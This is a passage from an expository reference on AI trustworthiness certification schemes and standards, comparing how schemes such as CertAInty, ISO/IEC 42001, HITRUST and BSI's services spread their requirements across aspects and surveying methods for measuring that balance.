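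An AI system can fail a criterion and still pass the assessment. The assessor records the discrepancy and carries it forward into a summary of that dimension, then into a judgement across all dimensions. A remaining gap may be acceptable if it is within reasonable limits and a trade-off makes it unavoidable. For example, publishing more about how a model works may make the model easier to attack.

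### Other broad catalogues

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose guidance was among CertAInty's sources, fits machine learning into aviation's existing safety process. Its March 2024 concept paper has four building blocks: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. The first block includes safety, information-security and ethics-based assessments. Like CertAInty, the guidance consists of objectives with means of compliance, and how many objectives apply depends partly on how much the system does alone. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, but not more advanced automation.

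EASA's blocks do not match the usual aspects of trustworthiness. The guidance puts explanations for developers and safety investigators under AI assurance and explanations for pilots and other users during operation under human factors, so a count of transparency objectives would have to include both blocks. Safety objectives are even harder to count, because safety is the purpose of the whole guidance and not a separate chapter.

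AI Verify, a testing framework that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched in 2022, has 11 principles. They cover most of the European and American lists and add repeatability, the ability of a system to produce the same results again. The original toolkit has technical tests for fairness, explainability and robustness. For the other eight principles, companies go through process checks and provide documents as evidence. Companies can do all of this themselves, and because the framework has no pass mark, the result is a report rather than a certificate.

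The German Federal Office for Information Security started from cloud computing. Its *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*, known as AIC4, adds criteria for machine learning to the office's general requirements for secure cloud services. The criteria cover seven areas:

- security and robustness
- performance and functionality
- reliability
- data quality
- data management
- explainability
- bias

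This list does not include human oversight. Poretschkin and colleagues objected that AIC4 does not specify the requirements for these risks or how to assess whether a particular system meets them.

The office has since begun work on a wider framework. It published a draft called A5 in July 2026 and invited comments until 31 August, according to usd's *A5* (2026), a security consultancy's summary. The first criteria form a basic module that applies to any technology or use. Auditors would work under ISAE 3000, an international assurance standard that is not specific to AI.

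Know Center, an Austrian research centre, offers a certification with a different idea of what belongs to trustworthiness. According to Know Center, an assessment covers seven criteria:

1. data protection and security
2. transparency, explainability and fairness
3. human oversight
4. digital sovereignty
5. economic viability
6. sustainability
7. digital humanism

Two of Know Center's seven headings, economic viability and digital sovereignty, are not on the European expert group's list or NIST's. Reliability and safety are on both lists but are not among Know Center's headings. The assessment guideline might still include accuracy requirements, perhaps under economic viability, but a customer could not tell from the headings. Before applying, an applicant must have had an assessment during a research or prototype phase. Experts at Know Center review each application, and the certificate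 is valid for 24 months. The applicant also commits to regular self-assessments.

### Schemes that choose a few aspects

IEEE's CertifAIEd programme covers only transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. For each, assessors consider factors that promote the property and factors that work against it. The programme does not cover reliability, safety or cybersecurity, so a medical device could satisfy the criteria and still need separate evidence that its diagnoses are correct. The first version of CertAInty covered only transparency and reliability.

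HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, offers an AI certification that covers only security. It is unusually open about the limits, listing ethics, privacy and safety as AI risks on the same level as cybersecurity that the certificate does not cover. Its examples include unfair bias, training a model on data without consent, and harm to individuals. The certification also excludes risks from employees' use of AI at work, which HITRUST planned to address in its general security framework through requirements such as training and acceptable-use policies.

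HITRUST has a separate risk-management assessment for organisations that want to examine AI risks more widely. HITRUST describes its security certification as a complement to ISO/IEC 42001, not a replacement, and warns that the security requirements are not exhaustive. Customers can learn from these statements what the certification excludes. In a scheme without them, customers would have to compare the requirements with another list to find out what was missing.

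The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is unrelated to the German federal office with the same initials, sells several separate services. *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* (Singal, October 2026) reports on three of them. They differ more by type of product and kind of evidence than by aspect of trustworthiness.

The biometric service applies to systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions. The EU AI Act classifies these systems as high-risk, and providers must demonstrate compliance before selling them in the EU. BSI is accredited to carry out the assessment. BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* describes an evaluation of technical documentation, quality management systems and supporting evidence.

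This service accepts a narrow range of systems, but providers have to address most of the usual aspects of trustworthiness. The Act's obligations for high-risk systems include risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, information for those who deploy the system, human oversight, robustness, security and accuracy. However, much of the evidence that BSI describes consists of documents.

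BSI's language-model service, *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*, does nearly the opposite. It applies to models that a customer has adapted for its own use, such as a chatbot that answers questions about an insurer's policies. BSI promises independent technical testing of the outputs in realistic uses, against defined, measurable criteria. The aims are accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability. The service description does not include the criteria, so an outsider cannot tell how many there are for each aim or how strict they are.

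The third service examines how well a provider identifies and controls the risks of a specific AI product, model or module. According to BSI's *AI Risk Management Assessment*, it follows NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management. It is meant for products that do not need a mandatory assessment. Because it assesses risk management, it could cover any aspect of trustworthiness, but the available description gives no fixed number of requirements for each.

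A company with an adapted chatbot could combine these services, commissioning tests of the chatbot's answers and a separate assessment of how the company manages the remaining risks. BSI also offers an assessment of claims about performance, bias and robustness, and a certification for AI agents under the AIUC scheme. If the chatbot's maker advertises only that "BSI assessed our AI", a buyer needs to ask which service it used.

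### Management systems

ISO/IEC published its standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. DIN's *Informationstechnik* (2025) is a draft German edition with text in German and English. Annex A of the standard contains 38 controls in nine groups. Controls are measures that an organisation can use to manage its AI risks. The standard does not sort them by aspect of trustworthiness, so the closest aspect, given in the last column below, is a rough match.

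| Group of controls | Controls | Closest aspect |
|---|---|---|
| Policies on AI | 3 | Accountability |
| Internal organisation | 2 | Accountability |
| Resources for AI systems | 5 | None in particular |
| Assessing the impacts of AI systems | 4 | Societal well-being, fairness |
| Life cycle of AI systems | 9 | Reliability, transparency |
| Data for AI systems | 5 | Data governance |
| Information for interested parties | 4 | Transparency |
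| Use of AI systems | 3 | Human oversight |
| Relationships with suppliers and customers | 3 | Accountability |
| Total | 38 | |

Under this matching, eight controls, about a fifth, mainly concern accountability. Safety, security and privacy have no group of their own, but Annex C lists them, along with fairness, robustness, transparency and others, as objectives that an organisation may consider when it manages risk. The organisation decides which objectives matter for its systems. It can also leave out controls from the 38 in Annex A if it justifies the omission.

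None of the controls sets a performance level for an AI system. The control on verification and validation, for example, requires the organisation to define its methods and criteria for checking a system. Suppose one hospital requires its skin-lesion classifier to detect 95 percent of malignant lesions and another requires only 75 percent. Both could satisfy the control if they documented their criteria and followed their procedures. An auditor might question the lower figure when reviewing the hospital's risk assessment, but the standard has no minimum for the auditor to cite.

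The standard sets no thresholds because it is meant for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, and no single error rate would suit them all. Fraunhofer's catalogue leaves out thresholds for much the same reason, but its users have to set target ranges and demonstrate the results for a particular system. A management-system auditor checks that the organisation has a working procedure for such decisions, and may look at individual systems only as examples.

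The standard's "Performance evaluation" clause is about the performance of the management system. The organisation monitors whether its processes work, carries out internal audits and has its top management review the results. Some of the standard's headings could give a different impression, because the table of contents from DIN, the German standards body, lists this clause after AI risk assessment, risk treatment and system impact assessment.

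In October 2021, while the standard was still a draft, a Fraunhofer team led by Michael Mock published a comparison of the two approaches, *Management System Support for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. It examined what organisations need in governance, management, and technical and organisational measures, and covered ISO/IEC's work in progress. Poretschkin and colleagues cite it in arguing that trustworthy AI cannot depend only on the properties of individual systems. Someone has to notice when a system drifts and have the authority to correct it. Their catalogue therefore includes some organisational requirements, although it is mainly about the product.

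EN 18286 is a newer standard for quality management under the EU AI Act. SecurityBrief UK reports that the European Commission requested a standard to support this part of the Act, and that the British edition appeared in 2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 addresses a management system, but it applies specifically to providers' quality management for high-risk systems, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 covers the governance of AI across an organisation.

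### The schemes side by side

The table covers the schemes and frameworks described above. "Unavailable" means there is no reliable public figure or statement, not that the value is zero. The counts use different units, so a larger number does not indicate a stricter scheme.

| Scheme | Object | Aspects | Counts | Strongest evidence demanded | Stated exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue, Poretschkin and colleagues | One AI application | Fairness; autonomy and control; transparency; reliability; safety and security; data protection | 19 risk areas: 2, 2, 4, 5, 3 and 3. Fairness has 12 measures, autonomy and control 9; other measures unavailable | Test reports, including tests on unseen data | Code quality, hardware security, safety and security risks not specific to AI, interaction of several AI components |
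| TRUSTED AI, Schweighofer and colleagues | One machine-learning system | Secure software development; functional requirements; ethics and data privacy | 3 pillars; requirements unavailable | Statistical test of minimum performance on independent samples | Unavailable |
| EASA guidance | Machine-learning applications in aviation | Trustworthiness analysis; AI assurance; human factors; safety risk mitigation | 4 building blocks; objectives per block unavailable | Verification of the trained model and the system | More advanced automation |
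| AI Verify | One AI system | 11 principles, from transparency to societal well-being | 3 principles with technical tests, 8 with process checks only | Technical tests, which companies can run themselves | Sets no pass mark |
| German federal office's AIC4 | AI cloud service | Security and robustness; performance; reliability; data quality; data management; explainability; bias | 7 areas; criteria per area unavailable | Standardised audit | Unavailable |
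| Know Center | AI tool, service, system or model | Seven criteria, including human oversight, digital sovereignty and economic viability | 7 criteria; requirements unavailable | Expert review | Unavailable |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | AI product or service | Transparency; accountability; algorithmic bias; privacy | 4 subjects; requirements unavailable | Unavailable | Unavailable |
| HITRUST | Deployed AI system | Cybersecurity | Unavailable | Unavailable | Ethics, privacy, safety, employees' use of AI |
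| BSI, biometrics | High-risk biometric system | Requirements of the EU AI Act | Unavailable | Technical documentation, quality management system and supporting evidence | Unavailable |
| BSI, language models | Adapted language model | Accuracy, relevance, safety and reliability of outputs | Unavailable | Independent technical tests | Unavailable |
| BSI, risk management | One AI product, model, module or system | Risk management, with no fixed division by aspect | Unavailable | Independent assessment of risk controls | Unavailable |
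| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management system | Nine groups of controls, not sorted by aspect | 38 controls: 3, 2, 5, 4, 9, 5, 4, 3 and 3 | Audit of processes and records | None by aspect; organisations can omit controls with a justification |

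## How can the balance of a scheme be measured?

Balance has to be judged against a standard, such as an equal share for every aspect, an outside list like the requirements of the EU AI Act, or experts' ratings of how serious each risk is. The table lists seven methods, from the weakest to the strongest. The first four need only published totals, while the other three need information about individual requirements, which many scheme owners do not publish.

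| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Counting requirements | Which aspects are empty | How much each requirement demands |
| Share per aspect | How a list of any length divides | Whether a small share means little content |
| MOCs per objective | Where one objective involves several demands | Whether those demands are tests or paperwork |
| Evenness index | The overall spread, in one number | Which aspects are thin |
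| Grid of aspects and lifecycle phases | At which stage the requirements stop | Which empty cells ought to have requirements |
| Crosswalk to an outside list | Which outside requirements have no match | Subjects that the outside list also omits |
| Classification by evidence and obligation | What an applicant has to do and prove | How well assessors carry out the checks |

### Counts, shares and ratios

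Counting the requirements for each aspect of trustworthiness is most useful for finding aspects that have none. Counts above zero depend on how finely the scheme owner divides the requirements, since one objective could be split into ten without giving the applicant any more work.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026), a governance framework for AI in transport, shows that much the same content can count as 154 requirements or as 12. To combine ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, it first splits each document into obligations that an assessor could check independently. ISO/IEC 42001 yields 55 obligations, 38 from the controls in Annex A and 17 from clauses in the main text. The Act yields 37, excluding eight on matters such as market surveillance authorities and CE marking, and NIST's framework yields 62. *UGAF-ITS* then merges these 154 obligations into 12 unified controls, according to *Bridging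 AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026).

A requirement can also serve two aspects. For example, requiring a system to log every operator override supports both human oversight and transparency. Counting the requirement under both aspects inflates the total, while counting it under only one understates the scheme's coverage of the other. Counting half under each keeps the total correct, but the applicant would have to meet the whole requirement for either aspect alone. Readers need to know which rule the analyst used.

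The count for each aspect also depends on which heading the objectives are listed under. If five of CertAInty's reliability objectives concerned adversarial attacks (an invented figure), moving them to cybersecurity would double the count there without changing what the scheme requires.

Shares make it easier to compare schemes of different lengths. But they add up to 100 percent, so an aspect can lose share because the scheme owner adds requirements elsewhere. Between the two versions of CertAInty, transparency's share fell from 40 percent to 21 percent, although the number of transparency objectives stayed the same.

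The number of MOCs per objective partly corrects for narrow objectives. But scheme owners can split or merge MOCs too, and the ratio gives a one-page statement the same weight as a month of testing.

### An evenness index

An evenness index condenses all the shares into one number between 0 and 1. A common choice is Shannon entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, divided by its maximum. Ecologists use the same formula to measure how evenly the animals in a habitat are spread across species. The formula is:

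E = −Σ p ln p / ln k

Here p is the share of requirements under one aspect, k is the number of aspects, ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ means the sum over all aspects. E is 1 if every aspect has the same number of requirements and 0 if one aspect has all of them. An aspect with no requirements adds nothing to the sum, but it increases k and so lowers E.

CertAInty has 134 objectives, excluding the five general ones. Human oversight has 62 of these, so its share p is 0.463 and −p ln p is 0.357. Adding the results for the other four aspects gives 1.226. The maximum for five aspects is ln 5, or 1.609, so the evenness is 1.226 / 1.609, or about 0.76. The same calculation for the 246 MOCs gives 0.82.

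We calculated those scores by taking the scheme's own five aspects as the complete list. If we add the three aspects that Forster and colleagues had planned but not yet covered, and count them as empty, k rises to eight and the scores fall to 0.59 and 0.64. The table adds two more yardsticks that use the headings of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which groups reliability, safety and security. All the scores are our own calculations from the published counts.

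| Yardstick | Aspects | Empty aspects | Evenness of objectives | Evenness of MOCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three European headings that CertAInty's aspects fit | 3 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CertAInty's five aspects | 5 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| The five aspects plus data governance, fairness and privacy | 8 | 3 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| All seven European headings | 7 | 4 | 0.54 | 0.53 |

The same 134 objectives are spread almost perfectly evenly across one list of aspects and quite unevenly across another, so an evenness score means little without the list it is based on. The two European rows are also approximate, because they move whole aspects rather than individual objectives. For instance, some of CertAInty's transparency objectives for auditors might belong under accountability, which would then not be empty.

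The index also has the problems of the counts it is based on. Splitting each of the two safety objectives into ten would raise the score for five aspects from 0.76 to 0.87 without giving the applicant more to do. Deleting 40 of the human oversight objectives would also raise the score, from 0.76 to 0.81, even though applicants would then have fewer objectives to meet.

The score also doesn't show which aspects have few objectives. A scheme with 62 objectives for safety and two for human oversight, and otherwise the same counts, would also score 0.76. The six dimensions of the Fraunhofer catalogue score 0.97 if we count its 19 risk areas, but this doesn't show that the catalogue is better balanced, because its risk areas are much broader than CertAInty's objectives. The index is more useful for comparing versions of one scheme, provided the aspects and the level of detail in the requirements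 stay the same.

### Aspects against lifecycle phases

Counting requirements in a grid, with aspects of trustworthiness as rows and phases of the system's life as columns, can reveal gaps that totals don't show. For example, a scheme might have 12 requirements on human oversight, of which nine are about design, three are about verification and none are about operation. None of the 12 would require anyone to check, a year after launch, whether the operators still notice the system's mistakes.

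CertAInty's developers could easily produce such a grid from their Jira entries. For other schemes, an analyst has to assign each requirement to a phase, and some fit several. For example, a rule that the applicant must record every change to the model applies from training to retirement. The analyst could count it once in each phase or put it in a separate column for the whole lifecycle.

Some cells can reasonably stay empty. For example, a scheme may have little to require about human oversight while a developer is collecting data. An empty cell is therefore a reason to ask the scheme owner why it is empty.

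### Crosswalks

A crosswalk to an outside list can reveal subjects that the scheme's own headings leave out. NIST has published a method for cybersecurity and privacy documents that would also work for AI. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, recommend three steps:

1. Identify what people will use the crosswalk for, and write down the assumptions behind it.
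2. Choose which kinds of relationship to record.
3. Evaluate each pair of items and document how they are related.

Many crosswalks skip the second step and record only that two items are related. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a mapping between one standard's control on identity governance and NIST's control on account management. The reader cannot tell whether the two controls are equivalent, whether one is part of the other or a precondition for it, or whether they only overlap.

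Mappings of AI documents can have the same problem. Sankaran (2025), in *Enhancing Trust Through Standards*, says that an international standard on data quality supports the EU AI Act's requirement for representative training data. That could mean an organisation following the standard meets the whole requirement or only a small part of it.

NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists five possible relationships between two items: equal to, subset of, superset of, intersects with, and not related to. These translate easily into a measure of how fully a scheme covers an outside requirement. Coverage is full if the scheme's requirement is equal to the outside one or a superset of it, partial if it is a subset or only intersects, and missing if nothing in the scheme is related.

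The small crosswalk below uses three requirements from the Fraunhofer catalogue as the outside list and compares them with CertAInty.

| Fraunhofer catalogue | CertAInty | Relationship | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose performance metrics and justify the choice | Define a suitable set of metrics for each high-level task, and justify the selection comprehensively | Equal to | Full |
| Choose a target range for each metric and justify it | Define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data | Intersects with | Partial |
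| Choose a definition of fairness and justify it | None, because fairness was still to come when the team published its counts | Not related to | Missing |

The second match is partial because CertAInty's MOC on justification covers the choice of metrics but not the expected values. Another objective might require applicants to justify those values, so a complete crosswalk would require searching the whole scheme.

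The result of a crosswalk also depends on how finely the analyst divides the requirements. If the first two rows were a single requirement to choose and justify metrics and targets, the table would have one partial match, one missing match and no full match. *UGAF-ITS* reduced this problem by dividing all its sources into independent obligations before matching them. Turning the result into a percentage is still risky. Giving half a point for each partial match would put the coverage in this table at 50 percent, but the half point is arbitrary, and three requirements are not a representative sample.

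Dhiman warns that crosswalks between standards and laws can mislead even when the wording matches. A company-wide data policy might satisfy ISO/IEC 42001, for example, but the EU AI Act would also require evidence about the data for each high-risk system. A control can also contribute to several legal requirements, each of which can need several controls. A good crosswalk therefore has columns for what each requirement applies to and its legal status.

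Documents with similar titles can also overlap only partly. ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act's article on quality management both concern how an organisation manages its AI work. However, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reports that the European standards bodies have confirmed that the standard does not cover all of the Act's quality-management requirements.

### Classifying requirements by evidence and obligation

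The strongest method is to read every requirement and record what evidence it calls for and whether the applicant must provide it. CertAInty's three kinds of MOC (process, documentation and technical method) are a good starting point for classifying the evidence. A requirement can be mandatory for everyone, mandatory only for certain systems, or optional.

The table applies this to the seven MOCs of the two objectives that Forster and colleagues publish in full. The classification is again this reference's own.

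| MOC | Evidence | Who has to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Define a set of metrics for each high-level task | Document | Every applicant |
| Define the expected performance on three data sets | Document | Every applicant |
| Justify the selection of metrics | Document | Every applicant |
| Document the methods of explanation | Document | Every applicant |
| Specify the rules behind a decision | Technical method | Applicants with rule-based models, such as decision trees |
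| Specify the attributes that mattered most | Technical method | Applicants with linear regression models |
| Use methods that make the model interpretable | Technical method | Applicants with white-box models, whose workings people can inspect |

Three of the seven MOCs require a technical method, but an applicant with a deep neural network would have to provide only documents. Other CertAInty objectives require tests of such a model, so these seven MOCs are weak evidence about the scheme as a whole. They do show that the strength of a requirement can depend on the system under assessment, so an analyst should repeat the classification for each type of system that the scheme accepts.

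A scheme's wording also affects the measurement. In ISO and IEC documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Both of CertAInty's published objectives begin with "the applicant should", so they would be optional under that convention. The certifier may well treat them as mandatory, but an analyst would have to check the assessment rules to find out. Organisations can also justify leaving out controls from ISO/IEC 42001, so 38 is the maximum number of controls that its annex requires.

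An analyst could also record where the evidence comes from. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes outputs, which are results in controlled settings such as benchmark scores, from outcomes, which are a system's effects on people and institutions after its release. A medical model might do well on test images and still fail to help patients if doctors ignore its warnings. A scheme with many tests could therefore have strong evidence about the model but none about its use.

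### Comparisons of many frameworks

Researchers have applied some of these methods to large sets of documents. An early example is by Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Concrete and Connected AI Risk Assessment (C2AIRA)*, who searched for frameworks in November 2022 and selected 16 that people were using to assess AI risks. They mapped these to the eight principles in Australia's AI ethics framework. Five of the 16 named no principles at all. The other 11 covered the principles as follows:

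| Principle | Frameworks that cover it |
|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental well-being | 11 |
| Human-centred values | 11 |
| Fairness | 10 |
| Reliability and safety | 10 |
| Transparency and explainability | 10 |
| Privacy protection and security | 9 |
| Accountability | 8 |
| Contestability | 5 |

Contestability means that people can challenge a decision and seek redress. The five frameworks that cover it are also the only ones that organise their questions by principle. They include ALTAI, Microsoft's impact assessment template and a draft of NIST's framework. NIST's final version has no characteristic called contestability, so Xia and colleagues must have relied on related content in the draft, which another team might have judged differently.

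The mapping records only whether a framework covers a principle, so a framework with one question on fairness counts the same as one with 50. This makes the coverage look very even, with an evenness index of 0.99 for the eight totals in the table.

Xia and colleagues also compared lifecycle phases and found larger differences. Seven frameworks specified no phases. Of the other nine, six covered the entire lifecycle and three focused on planning and design. Only one, a data-protection toolkit from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, organised its assessment by phase. In a third comparison, of risk types, all 16 frameworks covered weaknesses of the AI system itself, but only two covered the risks that remain after mitigation or that the mitigation introduces, and both did so briefly.

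More recent studies also measure depth. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how 684 federal documents, including proposed laws, cover 24 AI risks. Breadth is the share of documents that mention a risk. Depth is the share of those documents that describe specific measures against it, typically in a paragraph or more. The table shows the results for five of the risks.

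| Risk | Documents that mention it | Breadth | Documents with specific measures | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities of AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 | 22% |
| Competitive pressure at the expense of safety | 251 | 37% | 41 | 16% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 | 44% |
| Exposure to toxic content | 38 | 6% | 17 | 45% |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0% | 0 | None |

Security has by far the greatest breadth of the five, but documents that mention toxic content are twice as likely to go into detail about it as documents that mention security. An analyst could measure a certification scheme the same way. Breadth would be the share of requirements that concern an aspect, and depth would be the share of those that demand a test or set a minimum result.

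Hung and colleagues then compared coverage with need. Their yardstick was a survey in which 272 experts rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors to each risk, from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). The comparison has four steps:

1. Convert each rating v to a scale from 0 to 1 with the formula (v − 1) / 4.
2. Take all the documents that mention a risk, and calculate the share s that also mention the sector.
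3. Subtract s from the converted rating. The result is the attention divergence, which is positive if the rating exceeds the coverage.
4. Square the divergences for all 24 risks, take the average and then the square root. This gives one score per sector, in which large divergences weigh more heavily.

For example, the experts rated finance and insurance as extremely vulnerable to fraud and scams, but only 20 percent of the documents on that risk mention the sector. Their rating of 5 converts to 1, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8.

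A second version of the score includes depth. It replaces s in the third step with √(s × D′), where D′ = 0.1 + 0.9D. Among the documents that mention both the risk and the sector, D is the share that go into detail. With the 0.1, brief mentions still count. If none of the documents on fraud in finance went into detail, the divergence would be 0.86. If all of them did, it would be 0.55.

Finance and healthcare had the largest divergences once Hung and colleagues included depth. The law may still cover both sectors well, because the collection generally excludes laws that are not specific to AI, and both sectors have many of those. Ratings and shares of documents also measure different things, so the scores can show the ranking of sectors but not the size of a gap.

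Empty categories affect this score, as they do the evenness index. None of the documents mentions the risk category "AI welfare and rights", which raises every sector's score, so Hung and colleagues repeated the calculation without it.

Other recent comparisons use different criteria. Papakonstantinou and colleagues grade governance instruments as strong, partial or absent on dimensions such as measurement, assurance and lifecycle coverage. They conclude that no existing instrument combines basic governance, independent evidence of benefits and a signal that buyers can recognise. They argue for a certification that would combine all three, so their comparison favours their proposal from the start. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) compares 13 audit and assurance frameworks by how well they could support continuous monitoring, and a well-balanced framework could still do badly on that.

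The choice of category can reverse a ranking. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scores Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety policy, higher than the EU AI Act on alignment and control (2.3 versus 1.3), but gives Anthropic's policy only 0.3 on economic and systemic risks.

### Mappings made with language models

Classifying every requirement by hand takes a long time, and researchers increasingly use language models to do it. The data Hung and colleagues analysed came from a project by the MIT AI Risk Initiative and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes a pilot in which five language models and six human reviewers classified the same six documents. The team chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 and used it to classify more than 950 documents. By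 2026, *The MIT AI Governance Map* covered more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

Six documents are a small basis for trusting a thousand classifications, and the team was still working on a systematic validation when it published the map. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has also found that the model tends to classify a document as covering a risk when the document only contains language about governance. In a certification scheme, the same error could make an aspect look well covered because its name appears often. The scoring instructions are meant to prevent this. For example, a document that describes a governance structure counts as covering governance failure only if it explains how the structure could fail. Current models are more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is from 2025, and might make fewer such errors.

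Researchers usually report the agreement between two coders as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when one category dominates. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to halt AI agents, two coders gave the same answer for 91 percent of incidents on a preliminary question, but kappa was only 0.47. These figures imply that the coders would have agreed about 83 percent of the time by chance, because most incidents fell into one category.

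In an uneven scheme, coders can agree on most objectives but disagree about which ones concern a rarely covered aspect. Suppose two coders each decide which of CertAInty's 134 objectives concern safety, and each selects two, with none in common. They agree on 130 objectives, or 97 percent, but on no safety objective, and kappa is slightly below zero. Anyone who uses a model to measure balance should therefore report both percent agreement and kappa for each aspect, because high overall agreement could hide errors in the aspects with the fewest objectives.

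Language models can agree with people quite well when the question is clear. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, used a model to look for 24 AI risks in the public documents of 200 large companies. Agreement (kappa) on whether a company's text acknowledged any risk was between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a human, and between 0.43 and 0.72 for two humans. The model therefore agreed with people at least roughly as well as they agreed with one another. People then reviewed the classification for every pair of company and risk.

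The results were also unbalanced. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 percent acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15 percent acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Saeri and colleagues note that companies may manage risks they do not disclose, so their documents are an imperfect guide to what they do.

Agreement can be much lower when the question is vague. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers and two language models rated 280 papers for relevance to a review. Kappa was 0.31 between the two researchers and ranged from −0.008 to 0.172 for pairs of one researcher and one model. People can reasonably disagree about what is relevant, and they could disagree just as much about whether a requirement is "strong". Asking "does this requirement demand a test?" leaves less room for interpretation.

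*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) took a more cautious approach to 13 frameworks. Language models recommended a category for each measure against AI risks and gave their reasons, and a researcher then accepted or changed every recommendation. This is practical for a certification scheme, because a small team could review all 260 MOCs in CertAInty, whereas rating 1,000 documents for 24 risks produces 24,000 classifications. However, reviewers who see a model's answer first may be inclined to accept it, so it is safer for people to classify a sample of the requirements independently before they look at the model's results.

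## Should every aspect carry equal weight?

An evenness score shows how a scheme spreads its requirements across aspects, but not whether an even spread would be better. The High-Level Expert Group on AI called its seven requirements equally important. *Trustworthiness Assurance Assessment for High-Risk AI-Based Systems* (Stettinger, Weissensteiner and Khastgir, 2024) makes the same claim for high-risk systems, and adds that the requirements support one another and apply throughout a system's life.

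Equal importance could mean that every aspect has the same weight in an overall score, which would let an applicant make up for a poor result on one aspect with a good result on another. For Stettinger and colleagues, it means that a high-risk system must fulfil all seven requirements before anyone considers deploying it, so a good result on one can't make up for failing another. Neither interpretation implies that a scheme needs the same number of objectives for every aspect.

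The claim also has less legal force than it may seem. Stettinger and colleagues were writing about a draft of the EU AI Act. The Act's recitals describe the seven requirements as non-binding principles, and its binding requirements for high-risk systems follow a different list, with no heading for societal and environmental well-being. The expert group itself added that developers have to consider the context and tensions between the requirements.

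### When the use decides

Risk-based schemes base their requirements on how a system is used. Poretschkin and colleagues compare two systems that recognise handwriting, one that suggests how to complete a word and one that verifies signatures on contracts. The technology is similar, but wrong outputs are more acceptable from the first. The same reasoning applies to whole aspects of trustworthiness, so a scheme for systems that inspect car bodies could reasonably have many requirements on reliability and hardly any on fairness.

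Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Risk Assessment* that knowing a system's general use is not enough to assess its risk. They criticise the draft AI Act for assigning risk levels mainly by technology and area of application, and propose assessing concrete scenarios with a method from climate research. An assessor would consider the hazard, who or what is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and how people respond to the risk. For example, a chatbot that explains medicine leaflets would pose a greater risk to patients who live alone than to nurses who can check its answers.

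A scheme that weights aspects unevenly can therefore be right for its purpose, but this argument is strongest when that purpose is narrow. No single mix of requirements could suit every system that CertAInty is meant for, so how well the scheme fits a given system depends largely on which objectives the certifier selects.

### Rights that are not for trading

Others hold that some aspects, above all fundamental rights, must not be traded against the rest. The expert group's guidelines treat certain rights and principles, such as human dignity, as absolute. According to the European Commission, the guidelines also state that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Lawfulness is not one of the seven requirements, so a high score on one of them could not make up for breaking the law. The AI Act likewise bans some uses, including certain kinds of social scoring, however accurate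 the system is.

Most conflicts between rights are less clear-cut. For example, keeping a chatbot's conversations helps auditors trace its errors but interferes with users' privacy. For such cases, Novelli and colleagues propose using a proportionality test by the legal philosopher Robert Alexy, which weighs how strongly a measure interferes with one value against how much it protects another.

They also draw on a principle from British safety law, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It distinguishes three ranges:

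- Intolerable risks, which nothing but extraordinary circumstances can justify.
- Tolerable risks, which are acceptable only after all reasonably practicable reductions. On the usual interpretation, the duty to reduce them ends when the extra cost or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
- Broadly accepted risks, which need no specific measures beyond good practice.

This combines a fixed limit with room for trade-offs below it. A certification scheme could do the same by setting a minimum for each aspect and letting assessors weigh the aspects against one another only above those minimums.

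### Averages and minimums

A system can pass or fail depending on whether the certifier averages its scores or sets a minimum for each aspect. In this invented example, a certifier scores two insurance chatbots from 0 to 100 on four aspects and requires a weighted average of at least 70.

| Aspect | Weight | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 40% | 95 | 70 |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 85 | 80 |
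| Fairness | 20% | 80 | 80 |
| Transparency | 20% | 40 | 85 |
| Weighted average | | 79 | 77 |

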